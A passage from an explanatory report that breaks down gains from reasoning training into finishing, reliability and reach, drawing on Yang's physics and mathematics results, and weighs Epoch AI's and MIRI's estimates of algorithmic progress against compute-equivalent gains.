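where f is the share of answers completed, r is the share of completed answers that are correct, and 0 and 1 mean before and after training. Suppose a model completes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it completes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points come from finishing and 3 from reliability. (The formulas credit finishing with the overlap between the two effects. The other way round, the parts would be 21 and 4.5.)

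At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in score, whether the score rose or fell. Raising the limit often had the same effect as training. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

The next table gives the average change on physics problems when each pair had the token limit used in training.

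| Models | Finishing (points) | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| Sixteen whose starting model nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All twenty | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Average reach was only 0.3 points, so the total gain was about 4.6. That is a CEG of about 2 on the invented slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Physics made up little or none of the known training data for most of these models, and gains on competition mathematics were larger, about 7 or 8 points. Those would give a CEG of about 3 on the same slope.

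Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the starting model another 56 attempts at each of 121 of these, and it solved 87. After further checks, only 5 of the 144 looked like real improvements in physics ability. Some of the others reflected differences in how the models wrote their answers.

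#### How far the result goes

Yang's definition of reach allows for the fact that a model that fails eight times may succeed on the ninth, by subtracting the same kind of chance success by the starting model. Yang's treatment of problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes didn't finish is more debatable, because it counts gains on them as finishing or reliability. These gains made up about a tenth of the total where the starting model nearly always finished, and about a third where it often ran out of tokens. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models had got right.

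The grading was also strict. In a sample of 40 problems on which training had improved reliability, 12 of the improvements were due to the form of the answer or the grading. The true gain in reliability may therefore be smaller than the gain shown in the table.

Long training may still be an exception. The second version of ProRL accounts for two of the five real advances, and its reach would be 6.7 points if the unfinished problems counted as unsolved. Four of the five models with 7 billion or more parameters also had more reach than any smaller model, though part of the difference again came from the form of the answers.

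These small gains are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 10, because Yang's starting models already reasoned at length, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Yang therefore measured what further reinforcement learning adds after the largest change. The results also show that a token limit can easily create a gain. Yang recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in training, since a lower limit can also make training look harmful. Three of the models scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at their own higher limits.

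### Why total software progress can't confirm a CEG

Some researchers estimate how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

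To get its figures, MIRI took a score on an index of ten benchmarks and found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fitted a line to those models' compute over time, and repeated this for other scores. In the full post, the estimated yearly reductions in required compute range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score. The median is 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold.

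Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that results with such a wide spread depend too much on choices that shouldn't matter. He first blamed two large, inefficient models, but withdrew that criticism when removing them gave estimates of 16 and 44. He agrees that progress of this kind is probably faster than the older estimate of threefold a year.

MIRI's figures describe how quickly later developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. Those developers can catch up partly by training on a stronger model's answers, and the figures don't include the stronger model's compute. They don't include inference compute either. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same training compute, scores about 50 on the index with thinking and 41 without.

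A further problem is that the advantage of some pre-training methods grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers who keep comparing new models with an old algorithm can mistake one method's growing advantage for a series of new inventions.

Even an exact figure for total software progress wouldn't show how much each technique contributed. Suppose reasoning training had a CEG of 10. If total software progress that year was also a factor of 10, everything else, including better data and pre-training, would have contributed nothing. If the total was 50, everything else contributed a factor of 5. If it was 2, either the CEG of 10 is wrong or it doesn't apply to the same tasks. Epoch AI's 80% interval includes all three totals, so it is compatible with a CEG of 10 for reasoning training, but also with 2 or 30.
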